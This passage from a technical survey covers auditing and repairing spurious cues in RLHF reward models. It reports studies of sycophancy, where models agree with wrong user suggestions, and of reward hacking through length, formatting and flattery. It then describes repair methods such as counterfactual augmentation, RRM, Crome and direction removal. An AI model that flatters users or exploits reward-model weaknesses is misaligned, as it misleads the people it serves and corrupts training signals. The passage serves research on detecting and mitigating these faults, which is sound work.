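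| Reward model | Wrong suggestion overturns correct preference | Range across datasets | Correct answer still wins after correct suggestion | Correct suggestion fixes a mistake, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 55.3–86.9% | 60.2% | 27.8–61.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 33.6–59.6% | 84.0% | 18.6–69.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 19.5–36.5% | 95.9% | 35.3–57.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 26.5–75.6% | 99.6% | 70.1–96.3% |
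| Skywork-V2-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 11.7–51.0% | 89.3% | 27.3–50.2% |

A wrong suggestion overturned almost a quarter of correct preferences even in the least affected model. The rate varied as much by subject as by model. For Skywork-V2-8B, it was 51.0% in school mathematics but only 11.7% in PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

The third column of figures should be 100%, since a reward model that already prefers the correct answer shouldn't switch when the user suggests that same answer. DeBERTa nevertheless switched in 39.8% of cases. The added sentence seems to have disturbed its scores whatever the suggestion was, so its 63.3% probably overstates its bias towards agreeing with the user. Some of its correct preferences may also have been due to chance, because choosing at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. The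 pattern is much clearer for the AllenAI model, which almost never switched from a correct answer that the user supported, but switched from more than half of the correct answers that the user contradicted. In mathematics, correct suggestions fixed 96.3% of its mistakes and wrong ones overturned 75.6% of its correct preferences, so the user's suggestion usually determined which answer it preferred.

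The auditor could improve the test by adding a sentence that expresses no opinion, to see how many preferences change for unrelated reasons, and by keeping only questions on which the correct answer leads by a wide margin.

### The gap between agreement and correction

Fein and colleagues used one short response for each answer. A language model in training produces many responses that agree and many that correct, and the reward model's treatment of both groups determines which become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure this with the mean reward gap on prompts where the user is wrong:

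$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ agrees}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ corrects}\right]$$

In the example above, the average gap is −1.0. A positive gap means that the average sycophantic response earns more than the average correction.

Researchers gave a language model opposite instructions to generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, then scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. The rates were similar across reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

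These figures are the share of prompts with a positive gap, not the size of the gaps. On the other 60% to 70%, the reward models mostly favoured correction. The responses also differed in more than stance. The instruction for agreement told the language model to justify the user's answer and never acknowledge that it could be wrong, while the instruction for correction told it to put accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues warn that a reward model may prefer the more assertive or encouraging style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. One of their published prompts asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, so it contains no false belief to correct. The three reward models are also older and smaller than current ones, so the 30% to 40% is best read as evidence that positive gaps are common, not as an estimate for any model now in use.

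Before applying best-of-N selection, the researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, using responses from a different language model. As N increased, the share of selected responses that were sycophantic rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, and an average over all prompts could hide both effects.

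Under light training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the change in the probability of agreement is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta(x)}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the starting model agrees. With a gap of 0.4 and $\beta = 4$, a model that agrees half the time becomes 2.5 percentage points more likely to agree. If it agrees only 2% of the time, the increase is 0.2 points, because training has few sycophantic responses to reinforce.

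As selection gets stronger, its outcome depends more on the highest scores and less on the average. Suppose half of the responses agree with the user and score 1, and the other half correct the user. Of the corrections, 90% score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 5. The average correction scores 0.5, so the gap is +0.5. The probability that best-of-N picks an agreeing response is $0.95^N - 0.45^N$, because at least one of the N responses must agree and none can be an excellent correction. This probability is 50% for one response, 77% for four, 44% for sixteen and 4% for sixty-four. An auditor should therefore report the top scores in each group as well as the gap.

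### What judges and people prefer

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of answers to queries such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer in each pair validated the user's perspective and mirrored their language, and the other did not. People preferred the more agreeable answer in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models' average rate was close to that. The language-model judges preferred it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

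That average hides many disagreements. The reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from independent random choices. The human standard was also weak, since the published agreement rate implies that all three raters chose the same response in only about 19 of the 85 pairs with a clear majority. The raters' 50% result may therefore reflect disagreement or a failure to notice much difference, rather than a settled indifference to flattery. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's opinion, and might have responded differently to flattery of their own opinions.

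The judges' strong preference makes them a poor standard for this cue, and written instructions may not solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave three language models Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, and asked them to rank responses by its principles. They also had each model score the responses on 89 behaviours, and found the weights on those scores that best reproduced its rankings. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and close to zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B, despite its instructions.

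This reward is a weighted sum, so a positive weight on sycophancy means that a higher sycophancy score raises the reward. The weight is weaker evidence of why Gemma ranked the responses as it did, because the researchers estimated all 89 weights from about 800 rankings per model, and sycophancy may have been correlated with some quality that the other 88 scores missed.

Gaebler and colleagues first measured sycophancy by looking for features such as praise, but praise may be deserved. They replaced this measure with a counterfactual test, in which the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, obtains a new response and checks whether the substance of the judgement has changed. They also score "performative independence", or moving away from the user's view for show, which a test for excessive agreement alone would miss.

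### When raters reward agreement

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), gave early evidence that people favor responses that agree with the user. They labeled pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also had a positive effect on the scores of the preference model they studied. These were existing responses, so a quality outside the 23 features could account for part of the association.

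Bhattacharjee and colleagues also distinguished valid user claims from invalid ones, which is the most important distinction here. They used a language model to grade how much responses in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one. Community Alignment, one of the three datasets, contains choices by annotators in five countries.

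| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that people simply like flattery. But voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where it does the most harm. Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers reported any with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on so few could be off by more than 10 points. The responses also differed in ways other than agreement, and in Chatbot Arena they usually came from different language models.

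A reward model can learn to favour agreement from such data in two ways. In one, raters care only about correctness, but most users are right, so correct answers usually agree with the user. Agreement is then an ordinary spurious cue, and comparing groups of users who are right at different rates could expose it.

In the other case, raters like agreement itself. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 2.5 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for agreement. They would then choose a correction over an agreeable mistake 73% of the time, compared with 92% if they cared only about correctness. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would produce the same gaps as in the earlier example. Agreement is a real cause of these labels, so a method that recovers the causes of preference will correctly keep it. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the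 preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modelling.

Raters can prefer agreeable responses overall even when the reward learned from their labels favours corrections. Suppose agreeable responses beat corrections 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreeable response is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward gap depends on the average log-odds, which is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. An auditor studying human labels should report both the overall win rate and the average log-odds.

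An auditor can find out which explanation applies by showing people the same four combinations of user view and response that the reward model scored. If people choose the correct answer equally often whichever view the user expresses, the reward model's preference for agreement did not come from their preferences. The auditor should include people who wrote the prompts as well as independent raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who share a user's misconception will favour answers that repeat it, which would make the bias strongest when users rate responses to their own prompts. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users do this, is consistent with the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

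An auditor should test a reward model directly instead of inferring its preferences from a chatbot's behaviour, because a sycophantic chatbot may have become so before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open families of language models through training, using three tests of sycophancy. Models trained only to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result does not rule out that reward models encourage sycophancy.

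### Choosing an outside standard

For factual questions, a reference answer can replace raters' choices as the standard. The correct response should score higher whatever the user suggests. The auditor should test both cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong, because a reward model that learned to contradict users would do well only on the latter.

Feedback on a poem or an essay has no reference answer, but the auditor can require consistency. Gaebler and colleagues present the same text once from a user who likes it and once from a user who dislikes it, and compare a language model's ratings. For a reward model, the auditor can write one favourable and one critical review and score both under each prompt. The difference between the two reviews' scores should not depend on the user's opinion of the text. Consistency alone is a weak standard, because a reward model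 that always preferred the favourable review by the same margin would pass. Ratings from people who read the text without knowing the user's opinion would show which review the text deserves.

Praise is harder to judge than agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) notes that agreement can be checked against an external standard, such as the result of a subtraction, but that whether praise is genuine depends on context and intent. Praise for an easy answer may be right for a five-year-old but excessive for an adult. A developer needs a written rule for when praise is appropriate, which will reflect a choice about how the chatbot should treat people.

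Many claims can't be checked as true or false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim before judging the response, with separate categories for contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and unverifiable personal experiences. Their automated grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples when deciding whether agreement was inappropriate. Three of the researchers supplied the human labels, so this result shows that the grader can apply their standard, but other people might judge the examples differently. An auditor should publish the claim labels with the results, so that readers who disagree with a label can recalculate how much of the reward for agreement is inappropriate.

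## Removing a spurious cue from the reward model

Once an auditor decides that a reward model's dependence on a cue is a fault, the developer can retrain the model or edit its internal calculations. Most published repairs use retraining with counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited responses with chosen labels to the training data. Developers can also retrain the model with invariance penalties, which change the training objective instead of the examples.

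### Edited examples in text classification

Counterfactual augmentation comes from text classification. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. In the original reviews, the word "horror" predicted a negative label and "romance" a positive one. An edited review of a horror film still contained "horror" but had the opposite label, so the word no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

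The researchers trained a small neural network on 1,707 original reviews, on the edited versions, or on both:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. The second row suggests that the edits had patterns of their own that did not hold in ordinary reviews, which is a possible problem for anyone who trains on edited text. BERT, a larger language model, lost less accuracy between original and edited reviews.

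Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to explain why the method works. A hidden factor affects both a real cause of the label, $x_1$, and a cue, $x_2$, which has no effect on the label $y$. A regression gives the cue weight for the same reason that a reward model may reward length: the data contain only a noisy version, $\tilde x_1$, of the real cause. The weight on the cue is

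$$\beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde x_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y) - \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_1,x_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_1,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde x_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x_1,x_2)^2}$$

If every effect and every source of variation has size 1, this gives (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/(3 × 2 − 1) = 0.2. The real cause gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 1.

Now suppose an editor copies each example, reverses the real cause and the label, and leaves the cue alone. Every value of the cue then occurs once with each label and once with each value of the cause. Both covariances involving $x_2$ are zero, so the cue's weight is zero no matter how noisily the cause is measured. Kaushik and colleagues call the step from this model to real text speculative.

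### When edits cover too little

Augmentation can also do harm for the same reason. Suppose a label depends on two real features and the editors change only one. The other feature then occurs equally often with both labels, just as the cue does, so the model learns to ignore it.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, calculate when augmentation is worse than doing nothing. In their linear model, where the cue predicts the label as strongly as all the real features together, augmentation increases the error if the edited features account for less than $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 77%, of the real features' squared strength.

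They found the same problem when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets of 1,400 examples each. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a different dataset.

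Most sentences containing words such as "not" were already contradictions, and adding the edited examples strengthened this cue. On a test where negation was misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

These experiments used classifiers. The problem takes a different form in a reward model because its loss depends only on the difference between two responses. If the responses differ only in accuracy, their clarity cancels out, and in a linear model the pair neither raises nor lowers the weight on clarity. Pairs that the developer labels as ties are a greater danger, because if the responses differ in clarity as well as in the cue, training reduces the reward for both features.

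### Three kinds of training pair

Suppose a reward model favours responses that open with "Great question!" and the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. In the original data, people preferred "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" to "Boil it until it seems done". A developer could add three kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | One response | The other response | Label |
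|---|---|---|---|
| Cue added to the rejected response | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Great question! Boil it until it seems done. | First is better |
| Difference in a quality that matters | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Boil it for four minutes, then cool it in cold water. | First is better |
| Difference only in the cue | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Great question! Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Tie |

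Adding the cue to the rejected response trains the model to score the cue lower. A difference in cooking time trains it to score accurate responses higher. This can indirectly reduce its reliance on the cue, because the cue adds less to the prediction when the model measures quality better. The tie trains the model not to raise or lower its score because of the opening.

Suppose that in 1,000 training pairs, exactly one of the two responses has the opening, and that response won 800 times. As with "Yes, you are right.", a reward model that uses only the opening would give it $\log(800/200)$, or 1.4 points. Adding 600 pairs in which only the rejected response has the opening would lower this to 0, but adding 1,200 would lower it to −0.6, so the model would penalise the opening.

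A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Adding 600 ties would reduce the credit to $\log(1100/500)$, or 0.8 points, and adding 6,000 would reduce it to 0.2. Ties can't push the effect past zero, but getting it close to zero may take many ties while the biased pairs remain in the data. A real model's score also depends on the rest of the response, so the exact numbers would differ.

### Recombining responses across prompts

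A developer can create ties without editing any text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reuse responses written for other prompts. Their causal graph separates the quality of a response as an answer to its prompt from artefacts, which depend on the responses alone. To train a robust reward model (RRM), they shuffle the dataset twice and match each prompt with responses from two other examples. They label the new pairs by rule:

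- If only one response was written for the prompt, it wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Each original pair can produce up to 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. Training on all 14 would reduce the credit for the planted opening "Yes, you are right." from 1.4 points to about 0.13. Some credit would remain because the original pairs stay in the training data.

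Liu and colleagues tested the method on a model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better. Its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

RRM does not require a list of cues, but its definition of an artefact is too broad because it includes spelling and politeness, which can be judged without the prompt. Ties between irrelevant responses therefore train the model to ignore them. The definition is also too narrow because it excludes agreement with the user, which depends on the prompt, so recombining responses does little to separate agreement from correctness.

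### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, which names the qualities that should matter instead of the cues that should not. It works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities relevant to a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. For each quality, it rewrites a weak answer to improve that quality, or a strong answer to make it worse. The better version wins.
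3. Crome places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. Crome keeps those that this model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

Step 3 is there because improving an answer often changes other features too. For example, a more accurate answer may be longer, so step 2 alone could teach the model to reward length. When both answers are paired with an unrelated question, the extra accuracy has little value, and labeling them a tie discourages the model from rewarding the extra length.

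With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The second sum is smallest when the two scores are equal. Its weight, $\lambda$, is 1 in the experiments. The paper prints this sum with the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would push the scores apart.

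The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model:

| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome had the highest average score in all six combinations of language model and reward-model type, leading RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points. RRM scored higher than Crome on the harder chat questions in three of the six.

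The large gain on safety may come from information in Gemini's rewrites and labels about what a safe answer looks like, rather than from removing cues. RRM uses only the original responses, so it doesn't get this information. Crome still beat RRM when a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini, but Gemma could also have supplied new information.

Results on reWordBench are more relevant because the benchmark changes the wording of test examples but not their meaning. In one setting, Crome beat the other two methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Leaving out the ties made the results worse, so training on better and worse answers alone was not enough to make the model ignore irrelevant features.

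### Training against named cues

For each known cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither response had the cue and asked GPT-4o to write it into the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

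For these two features, the models had no excess preference to remove, so the new pairs overcorrected. A developer can avoid this by comparing the model with the chosen standard before creating any pairs.

*RewardExplainer* used the same kind of pair for its six suspected cues and filtered out rewrites in which the cue was missing or the chosen response was no longer better. It also fine-tuned a control model on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. The two tests for bias were JudgeBiasBench and RewardHackBench, which *HARVE* (2026) introduced. RewardHackBench contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a matching one that exploits a weakness of reward models. The table shows scores out of 100.

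| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so a study without them as a control would have greatly overstated the benefit of targeting. The targeted pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models. For the Skywork model, their advantage over ordinary pairs was only 0.4 points on RewardHackBench, or about five responses. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, fell slightly for two of the three models.

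### Giving biased examples less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses to decide how much each original pair should count in training. It uses simple rules to remove features such as formatting from the chosen response. If this greatly changes the margin between the current reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, the model is relying on those features, and DynaCF gives the pair less weight.

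Let $m$ be the original lead and $m_k$ the lead after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(|m-m_k| + \mu\,\mathbf 1[m_k<0]\right), \qquad w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

The $\mu$ term adds a penalty when an edit makes the rejected response win. If one edit reduces the lead from 1.0 to 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. A change of 0.9 points or more reduces the weight to its minimum of 0.1.

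The weights have to be updated as the model learns. On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of responses, calculating the weights once before training reduced overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while updating them throughout raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned which cues to use, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause problems later.

The largest gains were on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each test offers two responses, so random guessing would score 50%, and the smaller model only reached that level. DynaCF weakens the influence of biased pairs but adds no examples in which a cue accompanies the worse response.

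### Choosing which ties to use

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties reduce reliance on a cue most when a developer can afford only a limited number. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats changes in the model's probabilities as an implicit reward. In their log-linear model, a tie whose responses differ by $d$ in their spurious features has the gradient

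$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards and $\beta$ is a fixed training setting. If the model already scores the two responses equally, the gradient is zero and the tie teaches nothing. Their simplest method therefore picks the ties with the largest score differences.

Training on some ties can increase a reward model's overall reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model gives too much credit to both length and emojis, and a tie pairs a long response without emojis with a short one full of them. If the emoji response scores higher, training the model to score the two equally reduces the credit for emojis but raises it for length. If length varies much more than emojis in real responses, the added credit for length can affect scores more than the reduced credit for emojis.

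In tests where the cues predicted the wrong answer, a small neural reward model was more accurate with 500 selected ties than with 1,500 random ones. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, which reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a task with planted emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

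In these tasks, the researchers could change only the irrelevant details. With ordinary rewrites, a large score difference may arise because the rewriter damaged the response, so this selection method would favour false ties. A developer should check the highest-ranked ties by hand before training on them.

### Edits that need no retraining

Fein and colleagues remove a cue from the reward model's internal representation of a response. They collect pairs that differ in the cue, such as correct answers with and without extra words, and record the list of numbers $h$ that the model produces just before it calculates the score. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of each representation that lies along it:

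$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole component. Many reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum, $w^\top h$. For these models, removing $p$ from every representation is the same as removing it from the weights:

$$w^\top\left(h-(p^\top h)p\right) = \left(w-(w^\top p)p\right)^\top h$$

*HARVE* edits the weights this way, but it removes several directions at once, which it derives from a small set of good and exploitative responses. Across eight reward models, it reports better robustness than fine-tuning.

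The correction for length worked both on a model that rewarded length and on one that penalised it. For DeBERTa, which rewarded length, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-V2-8B, which penalised added length in mathematics, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Removing length lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing hedging did not change it.

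Removing the whole direction can also remove useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence from Skywork-V2-8B, the correlation between its preferred confidence level and its success fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half left the correlation unchanged. For another Skywork model, removing the directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, so a developer has to choose $\alpha$ separately for each model.

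The method did not solve sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They attribute this to agreement lying along the same direction as useful information in these models. Removing an average difference is too crude when the right response depends on whether the user is correct.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) edits individual neurons instead. It measures five features, including length and bold text, in 500 examples and finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the model scores a response, the method sets those neurons to their median values so that they no longer respond to differences between texts.

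The table shows the results for FsfairX on RewardBench, with separate columns for pairs where the better response was longer and pairs where it was shorter. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character.

| Method | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

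The paper emphasises that the neuron edit avoids the length penalty's trade-off between the two groups, but in FsfairX the edit changed very little, affecting about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons. In GRM, a smaller reward model, it affected about 21,000 and raised accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 45.7% to 47.6%. A correlation also doesn't show what a neuron does. A neuron that is active for long responses may be detecting detail, and editing it would remove a legitimate reason for a higher score.

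### Choosing a repair

Ties suit a feature that should never affect the score, especially one that a program can add or remove cleanly, such as triple spaces. Adding triple spaces only to rejected responses would increase the penalty on topics where Skywork-V2-8B already penalises them, while ties would move both rewards and penalties towards zero.

When a feature is only sometimes useful, the preference labels need to depend on the prompt. For lists, a developer could include how-to questions where the list is preferred and simple questions where the plain answer is preferred. For sycophancy, the training data could use the same four combinations as the audit, with the correct answer preferred whether the user is right or wrong, because labeling every agreeable response as worse would teach the model to contradict people.

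When the cues are unknown, RRM is the easier method to apply because it needs no rewriting. Crome takes more work but can also teach the model to recognise specific qualities, if the rubric covers enough of them. For a simple, known cue in a finished model, removing a linear direction is worth trying first because it needs only a few hundred examples and is easy to undo.

### Signs that a repair has failed

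Edited pairs can have the wrong labels. A rewriter may fail to make an answer worse, or may add a list that helps the reader. People should judge a random sample of pairs without knowing the intended labels. The sample should come from the pairs that remain after filtering, because filtering can concentrate mistakes. Suppose 5% of new pairs have the wrong label and the old reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If the developer keeps only the pairs where the model disagrees with the label, the correctly labelled pairs that remain will make up 19% of the original set and the mislabelled ones 4%. Filtering will have raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 17%.

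If GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected responses, its phrasing appears more often in them, and the reward model may also learn to penalise that phrasing. To test for this, a developer can have GPT-4o paraphrase responses without adding the cue, then check whether paraphrasing lowers their scores more under the repaired model than under the original. Having GPT-4o rewrite both responses in each pair removes much of the imbalance. Crome is partly protected because its rewritten answers are preferred when the rewrite improves them and rejected when it makes them worse.

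Accuracy may fall on difficult chat questions, or on prompts where the feature was useful, even if the average on RewardBench is unchanged. The developer should repeat the original rewriting test with a rewriter that did not produce the training pairs. An effect that has changed sign indicates overcorrection. The test should include related features, because a repair can strengthen one cue while weakening another, as NCSOFT's repair did with lists.

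## Checking the repaired reward model by optimising against it

A repaired reward model can pass every rewriting test and still train a worse chatbot. The tests use a fixed audit set, but training moves the language model towards whichever responses now score highest, and these may combine features in ways that the audit set doesn't. Once the repair stops one cue from earning reward, the language model may also learn to use a related one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues name this failure, prove that no score computed on the audit set alone can rule it out, and show what they consider an example in training.

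### What the trained policy depends on

The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies each response's probability under the starting model, or reference policy, by a factor that grows with the response's score. If $\beta$ is 1 and one response scores 2 points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4. The trained model's behaviour therefore depends on what the reference policy tends to write and on the size of the score differences.

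Ranking accuracy, the usual measure on benchmarks such as RewardBench, depends on neither. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training the same way as doubling $\beta$. A repair that happens to shrink the scores will weaken training as a whole, and a developer could easily mistake this for the effect of removing the cue.

### Linear reliance

Lamparth and colleagues describe a reward model by its linear reliance on a list of features $\Phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_K)$:

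$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aud}}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are the weights for which a weighted sum of the features best reproduces the scores, on average over the audit distribution. They are regression coefficients, so they measure association, whereas causal reliance is the effect of an edit.

Linear reliance and causal effect can differ greatly. In the earlier example, the reward model gives 2 points for correctness and nothing for length. Its linear reliance on length is 0.8 if the list contains only length and a constant, but 0 if the list also includes correctness. The causal effect of length is 0 in both cases.

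The repair that they analyse subtracts the estimated contribution of one feature from the score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The repaired reward model's linear reliance on that feature is now exactly zero on the audit distribution, and its reliance on every other listed feature is unchanged. A test of linear reliance on that distribution will therefore always pass, whatever happens in training.

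### Six outcomes

A developer can judge a repair by training two policies from the same starting model, one with the original reward model and one with the repaired version. The developer then checks whether the policies differ in true quality or in any spurious feature other than the one the repair targeted.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
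|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition counts a change in either direction, so a repair that made responses less flattering as a side effect would belong in the right-hand column. An auditor should report the direction of the change as well as the label.

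### Why the audit set can't separate them

The proof uses an artificial example with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model rewards all three equally, but only accuracy matters. The repair removes the reward for length. In the audit set, the three features are unrelated.

The proof then considers four reference policies that differ only in how length goes together with the other features in their own writing. With normally distributed features of variance 1 and $\beta = 1$, the repair has these effects:

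| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length makes the policy write longer responses, which also have more of whatever other features accompany length in that policy's writing. When the reward for length is removed, the policy loses those features too. Accuracy then improves or declines depending on whether the policy's long responses were usually less or more accurate than its short ones.

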